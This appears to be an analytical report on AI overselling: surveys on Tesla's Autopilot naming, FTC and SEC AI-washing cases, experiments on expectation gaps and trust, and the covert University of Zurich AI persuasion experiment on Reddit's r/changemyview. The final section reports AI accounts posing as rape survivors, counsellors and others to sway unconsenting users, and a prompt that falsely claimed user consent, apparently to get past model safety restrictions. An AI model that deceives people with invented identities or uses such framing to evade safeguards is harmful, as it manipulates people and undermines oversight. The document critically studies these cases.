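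The institute's 2022 survey of about 600 regular users found that 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12% of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The figure was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, even though its name is more modest. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, so what a system allows probably affects overtrust as much as its name does. Both surveys are now dated because Tesla has since changed its software and its names.

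None of these surveys measured crashes or driving behavior. Drivers who overtrust the software may well be slower to take over, but the surveys only recorded what people said they believed about safety. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas, after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. It is investigating cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. These are failures of the software, and the incident counts do not show what the drivers believed or whether the name played a role.

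In August 2025, a jury reached a $243 million verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, and a federal judge later upheld it. Electrek treats the verdict as proof that drivers were misled, but one verdict cannot establish that the name "Autopilot" causes crashes in general. Researchers would have to compare crash rates for the same system under different names to establish that.

### Effects on trust

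Lin's order also covered a group of buyers who said they would like to buy Full Self-Driving in future but could no longer rely on Tesla's advertising. The order does not show how many there were.

Tesla's subscriber numbers show no large loss of customers after the California ruling. Electrek reported that Tesla was claiming 1.1 million Full Self-Driving subscribers in early 2026, a total that included people who had bought the package outright. Ehsan puts active subscriptions at 1.48 million in the second quarter. The two counts may not be comparable, and Tesla had meanwhile made subscription the only way to get the software. People may also subscribe because they like what the software does, whatever they think of its name.

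## AI sales agents that could not sell, and "AI" run by people

In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the US company Air AI, five related companies and their three owners. The case is an example of AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a product contains or what that AI can do. Air AI's customers had paid for software and coaching that were supposed to make them money, and many say they got neither the income nor the promised refund. Apple's and Tesla's customers, by comparison, still had a working phone or car when the advertised feature fell short.

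### What Air AI promised

The FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI had, since at least February 2023, sold business coaching, a bundle of support services called the "Air AI Access Card", and licences to resell its services. Its main attraction was "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. According to CFO Dive, Air AI told customers that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days and that some could make millions.

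It also guaranteed refunds, typically promising buyers all their money back if they had not earned two or three times their investment within a set number of months, or if they were unhappy for any other reason. A guarantee like this is most persuasive to people who doubt the product. A sceptical shop owner could think the software probably wouldn't work and still buy it, because there seemed to be nothing to lose.

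According to the FTC, customers often did not earn back what they had paid. When they asked for refunds, Air AI rarely honoured the guarantee, and often stalled before cutting off contact. Some lost as much as $250,000, and many buyers were small business owners who ended up in debt.

The FTC also accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed, but the agency's announcement of the case included no measure of how the AI handled a conversation. Air AI had promised its customers income, but some may have lost money because of bad software and others because of a bad business plan.

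The FTC filed a settlement with Air AI and its operators on 24 March 2026. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because they could not pay. They must pay $50,000 within 60 days, and the suspension depends on their sworn financial disclosures, according to Digital Policy Alert.

CFO Dive reports that the FTC accused Air AI of taking roughly $19 million from customers. The settlement payment is about 26 cents for every $100 of that, and a fifth of what the FTC says a single customer could lose. The settlement bans the operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without evidence. The bans may protect future customers, but they do very little for those who have already paid.

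### How the FTC decides whether a claim is deceptive

The FTC first considers what a reasonable consumer would take an advertisement to mean. According to its guide for businesses, the advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead that consumer about something "material", meaning important to the decision to buy or use the product. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive.

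The FTC also asks whether the seller had a reasonable basis for the claim before the advertisement ran. Under its substantiation policy, a company without that basis can break the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC considers whether the claim is true when deciding how to respond. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, as in "tests prove", the FTC expects the seller to have at least that level of proof.

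None of these steps requires the FTC to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone, so the philosophical dispute over whether deception must be intentional makes little difference here.

A reasonable buyer would probably take Air AI's promise of tens of thousands of dollars in 30 days as a forecast based on earlier customers' results. The forecast was material, since income was the reason to buy. To support it, Air AI would have needed good records of what its customers had earned.

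The test is easier to apply to Workado, which sold a tool for judging whether a human or an AI program had written a text. Customers pasted in their writing, and the tool highlighted sentences in red, orange or green according to how likely they were to be AI-generated. The company advertised it as 98.3% accurate. A limited version was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use.

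A reasonable customer would expect the tool to be right about 98% of the time on the text they gave it, which was mostly marketing copy and other everyday writing. Accuracy was also clearly material, because a detector that is often wrong is of little use. The FTC alleges in its *Complaint* that Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on this kind of everyday writing. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

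Workado took the 98.3% figure from the students' published tests on academic text. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-generated writing was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated writing. Workado advertised the academic result even though the results for the kind of text its customers needed to check were freely available online.

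The 53.2% figure is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, although the FTC called 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" when it announced the case in April 2025. Accuracy also depends on how often the model recognises human writing. If both figures come from a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model got about 96% of the human texts right, and most of its errors were AI texts it missed rather than human texts it wrongly flagged.

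This was still a serious problem for marketers who used the tool to check whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, because a green result could easily have given them false confidence. The FTC finalized an order that requires Workado to have reliable evidence before making accuracy claims and to email eligible customers about the settlement. The agency's summary of the order doesn't mention refunds.

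### Hidden workers behind the automation

Workado's customers could have discovered the problem by testing the tool on texts whose authors they knew. Such a test fails when people secretly do the work a company attributes to AI, because the product may appear to work perfectly.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, brought two such cases in 2025. One was against the founder of Nate, a shopping app, and the other was against Presto Automation, which sold an order-taking system for drive-through restaurants. The table compares what they claimed with what the SEC says happened.

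| Product | Claimed share of orders completed without human help | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Nate, February 2020 | 93% to 97%, or over 99% on the sites its target customers used most | Almost none |
| Presto's own system, original version, from September 2022 | Over 95% | None |
| Presto's own system, newer version, June to December 2023 | Over 95% | About 30% |

Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that after a shopper tapped "buy", AI completed the purchase by choosing the right size, filling in the payment and delivery details, and confirming the order. But according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did this by hand. Saniger had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently.

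Before one investor put money in, one of its employees tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those investors' later orders quickly. Most employees didn't know the automation rate either, because Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed it and called the data a trade secret.

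The same employee asked Saniger how often a human "needs to get involved" today. He gave a figure of 93% to 97%, with odd qualifications: it covered "the automation piece only", and he assumed that Nate's users fairly represented the whole world. He didn't mention the workers, who were handling virtually every order at the time. His lawyers might argue that he was describing a hypothetical, although the question was about the present.

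In June 2021, a Nate employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate finished raising about $34 million from investors, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. Nate did not begin to automate a significant share of orders until that autumn, and it did so with simple bots that worked only on the websites they had been built for. Saniger had earlier told investors that bots like these crash whenever a shop changes its site.

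The hidden workers mattered to investors because software can handle many more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. Nate's dependence on its workers became obvious inside the company when a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases. The National (2025) reports that Nate responded by opening another call centre in Romania.

Outsiders learned about the workers from a June 2022 article in *The Information*, a technology news site (Fortune, 2025). Nate then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Its investors had put in more than $42 million and lost almost all of it. The timing suggests that the article destroyed their trust in the company, although the SEC quotes no investor who refused to invest because of it. Shoppers probably lost much less, since the workers did buy the items shoppers had ordered.

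Saniger has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges of securities and wire fraud. Earlier cases over false AI claims mostly ended in settlements without admission of wrongdoing, so courts have not had to decide how far liability extends. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, Saniger's case is the first to head towards trial. The court scheduled a conference in the criminal case for 5 November 2026.

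Presto's system did use some AI. Software turned a driver's spoken order into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. The software then read a confirmation aloud. Drivers heard an automated voice and had no obvious way to tell that a person was involved.

Presto calculated its figure of over 95% by counting only the times when restaurant staff had to step in, as the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) explains. That figure could help a restaurant manager estimate how much time the staff will save. But Presto gave it to investors as a "non-intervention" rate, without mentioning the workers abroad, and also told them that the product eliminated "human order taking". In August 2023, it claimed to take over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*.

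In October 2022 a Presto executive warned against quoting an automation rate to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was not telling investors that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the orders, but it was much closer to the truth than the automation rate Presto gave publicly.

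Presto corrected its claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed their help. In December it explained that this figure applied only to a few restaurants testing the newer version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others. Even Presto's own measure, which ignored the off-site workers, averaged 85%.

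Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The company paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, and the SEC said it had considered Presto's finances. The main violation required only negligence, so the SEC did not need to prove that anyone at Presto intended to deceive investors.

According to the SEC's order, an asset manager advised Presto in December 2022 to be open about how small its AI business was. The manager warned that people who had to discover this for themselves would be "very unlikely" to invest "now or later". This is one professional's prediction, but it suggests that investors may punish a company for concealing a weakness as well as for having it.

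### How far enforcement should go

US officials often justify these cases by saying that false claims damage trust in honest companies. When prosecutors charged Saniger, for example, the acting US attorney said that such deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". This is plausible, but neither the prosecutors nor the FTC gave any measurement of the effect.

The FTC's leaders also worry that too much enforcement could hold back useful products. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

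Rytr had a feature that wrote customer reviews. Under its previous chair, Lina Khan, the FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*. Some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews with it. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency's new leaders argued that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. They listed three situations in which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

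- it supplies sellers with deceptive marketing material,
- its product is inherently deceptive, or
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

They concluded that Rytr's case fitted none of these. A customer could use the feature to draft an honest review, and the FTC had not alleged that anyone had published a fake one. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original decision and now chairs the agency, argued that the same reasoning would also count against makers of pencils and paper.

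The original case was weak in that it lacked evidence that anyone had published fake reviews. The pencil comparison is less convincing, because a pencil does not invent details about a product the writer has never used. Someone who generates thousands of reviews is also unlikely to be drafting honest ones, which might have given Rytr reason to suspect that the reviews were fake.

Rytr's case was about what customers might do with a product that worked as advertised. Cancelling the order therefore does little to protect companies that lie about what their products can do, and the FTC promised to keep pursuing them. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach" of less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against false claims about them.

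The FTC's later cases fit that description. In May 2026 it acted against three marketing companies over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleges that the service listened to nobody and that the companies resold email lists at a large markup. They agreed to pay $930,000 in total. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) reports that this was the agency's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024 and that seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

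In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers away from accuracy. Under the proposal, a wrong answer alone would not show deception, but a company could be liable for misrepresenting how often its system makes mistakes, or for designing the system to put an undisclosed goal ahead of the accuracy users reasonably expect. This could extend enforcement well beyond cases like Workado's, because the FTC would rely on a general expectation about AI instead of a specific advertised figure.

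State governments are bringing their own cases. In October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving Arizonans about the safety of ChatGPT (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). This is still an allegation, and "safe" is harder to test than "98.3% accurate". Much may depend on whether OpenAI made specific promises about safety or only offered vague praise that counts as puffery.

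## Experiments on promising more than an assistant delivers

US officials say that false claims about AI damage trust, but the cases against Apple, Tesla and Air AI produced almost no measurements of the damage. Experiments can provide some measurements, because researchers can give people the same assistant and change only how it is described.

These experiments concern the expectation gap, the difference between what a person expected from a product and what they think it delivered. *Expectation disconfirmation theory* holds that people judge a system against their expectations rather than a fixed standard. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) explains that the same message can disappoint someone who expects sophisticated AI and please someone who expects a simple program. A bold promise may therefore attract more people to a product but leave them less satisfied.

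In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) set out two rival predictions about how people rate a product that falls short of their expectations. Under *contrast theory*, people notice the gap and rate the product lower for it, while under *assimilation theory* they see what they expect to see, so high expectations raise their ratings.

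Suppose someone with accurate expectations would rate an assistant 6 out of 10, but an advertisement leads a buyer to expect a 9. Contrast theory predicts that the buyer will rate it below 6 after using it, and assimilation theory predicts a rating above 6. A fall from 9 to 6 would support neither theory, because the buyer may simply have learned what the assistant can do. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to give people different descriptions of the same assistant and compare their ratings after use.

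### The travel assistant of 2020

Khadpe and colleagues asked 140 people to plan a holiday from Montreal by text chat. The participants thought they were using a bot, but trained customer-support workers wrote the replies, using a fixed database of flights and hotels. Some participants read that the bot resembled a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, which suggests low competence. Others read that it resembled a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and a control group read no description. The workers did not know which description, if any, each participant had read.

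In a separate study, 80 other people each read one of the four descriptions and, without using the assistant, rated how willing they would be to try it. All ratings below are on five-point scales.

| Rating | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it (separate study) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
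| Intention to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The impressive descriptions attracted far more interest, but people who had read the modest ones were happier after using the assistant. Their intention to keep using it was also stronger, by about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

This supports contrast theory, but it is weak evidence about products that fall short of their advertising, as Siri did for iPhone buyers. The assistant in the experiment was human and good at its job. Even people who had read the high-competence descriptions rated its usability higher after use (3.58) than they had expected to (3.10). The experiment therefore shows that modest descriptions can make a good product more pleasing.

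The effect may also depend on an extreme description that few companies would use for a booking service. In a follow-up with 120 people, Khadpe and colleagues compared five levels of competence. Intention to keep using the assistant averaged 4.42 when it was described as a "toddler" and between 3.35 and 3.55 when it was described as a "young student", "recent graduate" or "trained professional". The differences between "toddler" and those three descriptions were the only statistically reliable ones.

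### Tests with real chatbots

The travel experiment predates ChatGPT and involved no AI. The closest test with real chatbots is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026). It gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, along with a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For instance, some people used GPT-3.5 after reading that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

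Before use, people with an oversold model rated it higher than people with an undersold one, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease of use and 0.66 for intelligence. After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but the oversold group's were still higher. Morabito and colleagues give no effect size for the remaining gap. Its direction is the opposite of the 2020 result and fits assimilation theory better. The oversold group's higher ratings are more notable because that group had weaker models on average, since the best model in a family cannot be oversold.

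However, people who felt that the model had exceeded their expectations raised their ratings, and people who felt it had fallen short lowered them. An increase of one standard deviation in "expectations met" was associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation in each rating. The quality of the finished work, as scored by another AI model, had no reliable relationship with the change in ratings. That quality depended on which model people had actually used, not on how it was described to them.

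The description also affected how people worked. In the acronym task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers were about twice as close to the model's wording. They may have left more of the work to the model because they believed it was strong.

Two older studies of sham AI also support assimilation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who read that an AI was adapting a task to them thought they performed better, although their error rate did not change significantly. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people still had high expectations of a sham system after using it, and that even negative descriptions of the system did not remove those expectations.

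These results conflict less than they seem to. People can rate a product lower for a shortfall only if they notice it. Travellers can see whether a bot has found a suitable hotel, but users would find it much harder to tell whether an invisible system is helping them concentrate. The size of the gap may matter too, since a toddler and a trained professional are further apart than two versions of GPT.

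### Whether one visible ability suggests others

People who see an AI system demonstrate a few abilities may infer that it has many more. Mao, Shi and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 270 US Reddit users (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026). Each participant saw a Reddit post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it. For some, the assistant only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

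People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also rated it about 0.26 standard deviations higher on intelligence and 0.22 higher on ability to analyse the post, but neither difference was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Ratings of how honest the assistant seemed, and of whether it seemed to have the user's interests in mind, did not differ reliably. The explanation did not make the assistant seem more intelligent.

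Participants' trust in the functions they saw therefore carried over little, if at all, to the assistant's other qualities. A small effect remains possible, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects. Participants who *thought* the assistant was versatile also tended to think it was intelligent, and those who thought it intelligent tended to trust it. But they answered all these questions in one survey, so a generally good impression could explain the pattern. Participants only looked at prepared output and had little chance to test the assistant. The assistant did display its three functions, so the experiment did not test false claims.

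### What people do after an AI makes a mistake

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that users often don't learn quickly to ignore a bad assistant. If they did, overselling should matter less. In one of their four experiments, 420 students either discussed science and logic questions with an AI adviser or received its answer as a hint. The adviser was right about either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

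| Type of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, student did not learn them | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, student learned the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, student did not learn them | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers after each question became much more wary of the bad adviser. Without that feedback, its record made no reliable difference. The good adviser's record also had a downside, since two thirds of the students who had seen it proved right then gave up a correct answer on its advice.

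Trust in these experiments started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. Among students who got no feedback, 89% accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question when they felt unsure about it, even though the adviser had been wrong four times running. The instructions had warned all students that the adviser "may not always be correct". Without an unwarned group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped a little, but it clearly did not stop students from relying on bad advice.

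People will pay less for an AI tool when they see it make more mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes. The participants then bid to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew a diagram correctly. The average bid was $0.27 after one mistake, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams made no reliable difference to the bids.

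The fall of six cents is modest. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, a try would be worth $0.45 after one mistake and $0.25 after five, a fall of 20 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability.

### Apologies, explanations and corrections

In an experiment reported in Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people spent about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, an "expert" chatbot or a web page later corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when the expert chatbot (4.79) or the web page (4.76) made the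 correction. These differences are medium-sized, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

Sen and Lee conclude that a chatbot avoids damage to its credibility by correcting itself. Their experiment does not show this, because they did not measure trust before the error or include a group whose chatbot did not correct the error. Self-correction did better than correction by others, but the chatbot may still have lost some trust.

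After a robot fails, an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective ways to restore trust, according to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments. A robot that promises to do better and then fails again loses more trust than one that makes no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises all stop working as failures accumulate. In work that *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews, none of these responses brought trust back to its original level after repeated failures, although the failures may have come too quickly for trust to recover.

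*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake. They agreed much less about what a chatbot should say after inventing a fact, and some found the apologies too long. People who like an apology may still not rely on the chatbot again.

Lowering expectations is another possible repair. Khadpe and colleagues suggested attracting users with a competent image and then having the assistant admit, early in the conversation, that it is still learning, but they did not test this. The advertisement would still be just as misleading, because people would learn the truth only after deciding to try the product.

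None of these repairs makes an assistant more accurate. If it is still unreliable, an apology that restores people's reliance on it creates overtrust.

### Trust in the maker and in AI generally

Nearly all these ratings concern the assistant. Mao and colleagues asked whether it seemed honest, for example, but not whether its developer did. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether Apple's or Tesla's customers would trust those companies less after a broken promise.

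Users may also struggle to tell whether an assistant is weak or was instructed to mislead them, which would leave them little basis for deciding whether to distrust the product or the people behind it. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who had seen their adviser get four answers wrong rated it almost equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The researchers had given it that instruction.

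There is better evidence that one AI system's failures affect trust in others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research by Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalise more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people. These findings give some support to the officials who say that false claims hurt honest companies, although the studies tested poor performance, not false advertising.

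### Short sessions and small stakes

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Conversations in Khadpe and colleagues' study took at most 20 minutes, and Morabito and colleagues saw each person only once. A first impression may fade over months of use, or frustration may build up as the same feature keeps failing.

A few studies cover longer periods. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, people rated the health messages they received over the course of a programme. Their preferences changed when they learned how each message had been produced, regardless of their earlier ratings. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study in which early expectations still affected ratings after weeks of using a service. They also cite interviews with people who kept running into the limits of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant and ended up using them only for simple tasks.

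None of the participants had bought the product. Anthis and colleagues' bidders came closest, but they were spending cents that the researchers had given them. Spending their own money could change the results in either direction, because a buyer who has spent $1,000 on a phone may feel more cheated by a missing feature or be keener to believe the purchase was a good one.

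## The secret AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who, unlike the participants in the overselling experiments, had not agreed to take part. The researchers used accounts that appeared to belong to humans to post AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, to see whether the comments would change people's minds. The case is unusually well documented because the researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done, and Reddit let the moderators release the comments.

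### The forum and its rules

About 3.8 million people subscribe to r/changemyview. A user posts an opinion that they accept may be wrong, and others argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster awards it a delta (Δ). In one discussion about paying teachers more in subjects with staff shortages, the poster gave a delta to a reply about resentment between colleagues and thanked its writer for raising factors the poster had ignored.

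The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. Its moderators called it "a decidedly human space" in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), so members had good reason to assume they were talking to people. That assumption affects how much weight they give an argument. A reply that begins "I work with abuse victims" offers first-hand evidence as well as reasoning, and readers usually have to take the writer's word for it.

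### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the model saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, the model also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
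- In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The first two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For each post, the software generated 16 possible replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content. One of the team's accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes.

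The instructions for guessing users' traits told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The users had done neither. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, interpret the false claim as a way around the models' safety restrictions. That is probably right, since the instructions also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

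The team started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, meaning they could still read the forum but other users could not see their posts. The other 13 kept posting, making about 10 to 15 comments a day in total, according to Ho in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

Many of the comments included an invented life story. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. An account posing as a former surrogate mother argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. A reader might doubt a general argument that surrogacy does no harm, but would find it much harder to dismiss someone who appeared to have been a surrogate.

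### How often the comments earned deltas

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The archive that the moderators released, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*, holds only 1,532 comments. Some of the missing 251 may have disappeared before anyone compiled the archive, but no one has published an explanation.

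The number of posts the researchers replied to is also uncertain. Their draft gives 1,061, but the archive covers 1,515 discussion threads, each started by one post. They wrote the draft while the experiment was still running, so some of the extra threads may be later ones. Others may come from the shadow-banned accounts. The archive includes 33 accounts, and only 13 escaped the early bans, so at least 20 must have been shadow-banned. The archive also spans five Reddit forums, which suggests that some of its comments were not part of the main experiment.

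These differences matter because the success rate depends on what the deltas are divided by. The table's last column compares each rate with 2.7%, the researchers' figure for human commenters.

| What the deltas are divided by | Number | Deltas | Success rate | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported comments | 1,783 | 137 | 7.7% | 2.8 |
| Comments in the archive | 1,532 | 137 | 8.9% | 3.3 |
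| Posts counted in the draft | 1,061 | 137 | 12.9% | 4.8 |
| Posts analysed in the draft | 478 | about 70 | about 14.6% | 5.4 |

The researchers analysed only 478 posts because more than half of the original posts had since disappeared from the forum, and they discarded those. The figure of 70 deltas is an estimate that assumes the three conditions were about equal in size, so that the overall rate is the average of the three rates in the draft.

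None of the four rates is clearly right. The 7.7% is probably too low as a measure of persuasiveness, because the 1,783 comments may include some from shadow-banned accounts, and a comment that nobody can see cannot earn a delta. The 12.9% may be too high, because some of the 137 deltas may have come from posts outside the 1,061. The total of 137 looks sound, because it averages between 10 and 11 deltas for each of the 13 accounts, and public counts for individual accounts range from 6 to 12.

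### Three to six times as persuasive as whom?

In the draft, the researchers reported success rates "between three and six times higher than the human baseline". Personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and community-aligned comments 9%.

The human figure of 2.7% covers direct replies to a post. The researchers counted a reply as successful if it or any later comment in the conversation beneath it earned a delta, which favors the humans. But the figure averages everyone who replied, including people who wrote one hasty sentence or arrived after others had made the best points. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts and was posted early. The researchers adjusted for the timing and found that their results held.

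They also compared the AI comments with those of people who had posted at least 30 comments in the forum during the previous year. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99% of these users, and the generic comments beat 98%. Against "experts", who had already earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the personalised comments beat 98% and the generic comments 96%, but the community-aligned comments beat only 75%. This is stronger evidence than the sixfold figure because it shows that the AI did well against practised debaters, and not only against an average that casual commenters pull down.

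The comparison may favour the AI. The researchers dropped posts that had disappeared, but do not say in their draft whether they did the same for the human rates. If people who delete their posts are also less likely to award deltas, leaving their posts out of only the AI's figures would exaggerate its advantage. The software also skipped posts about recent events, which raises the same problem.

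More seriously, the AI comments could include any biography that helped the argument. An honest human commenter cannot take on a new identity for each discussion, such as rape survivor, surrogate mother or veteran. Some human commenters surely lie too, but the experiment had no condition in which the models had to argue without inventing experiences. It therefore cannot show how much of their success came from the arguments' quality and how much from false testimony.

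Alpert and Adams also point out that some of the posters may have been bots, in which case language models were persuading language models. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) adds that some of the human commenters in the baseline may have used AI to sharpen their arguments. That would have narrowed or widened the measured gap between humans and AI, depending on how well those comments did.

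The researchers guessed at users' ethnicity and politics to personalise some comments, but this seems to have achieved very little. Personalised comments did only about one percentage point better than generic ones. The margins of error overlap almost completely (13% to 25% for personalised comments, 12% to 23% for generic ones), so any benefit was too small for the experiment to detect.

The broad conclusion that AI can be more persuasive than most people does not depend on this experiment. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the conclusion agrees with laboratory findings. But outsiders will probably never be able to fully check the calculation of how many times more persuasive the AI was, because the researchers later agreed not to publish their results.

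### What the comments contained

The archive lets outsiders study what the models wrote. Jaidka and Ahmed used another language model to label each of the 1,532 comments. They looked for "identity adoption", in which the supposed author claims an identity such as lawyer, immigrant or survivor, and "identity targeting", in which the comment refers to the identity of the person addressed.

They found adopted identities in 42.9% of comments and targeting in 46.1%. At least one of the two appeared in 67.2% of comments, so about 22% contained both.

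The 42.9% figure is more important for identity deception because every one of those identities was false, even a casual "I work in tech". The targeting figure is harder to interpret because the labelling model seems to have applied the definition loosely. In one published example, it labelled the word "teenagers" as targeting in a comment about why teenagers seek mental health diagnoses. The figure therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the comments exploited something personal about the reader.

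Jaidka and Ahmed also recorded the methods used to establish authority in the comments. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research, while only 4% cited formal qualifications. Invented ordinary experience was therefore more typical than the invented doctors and lawyers in press reports.

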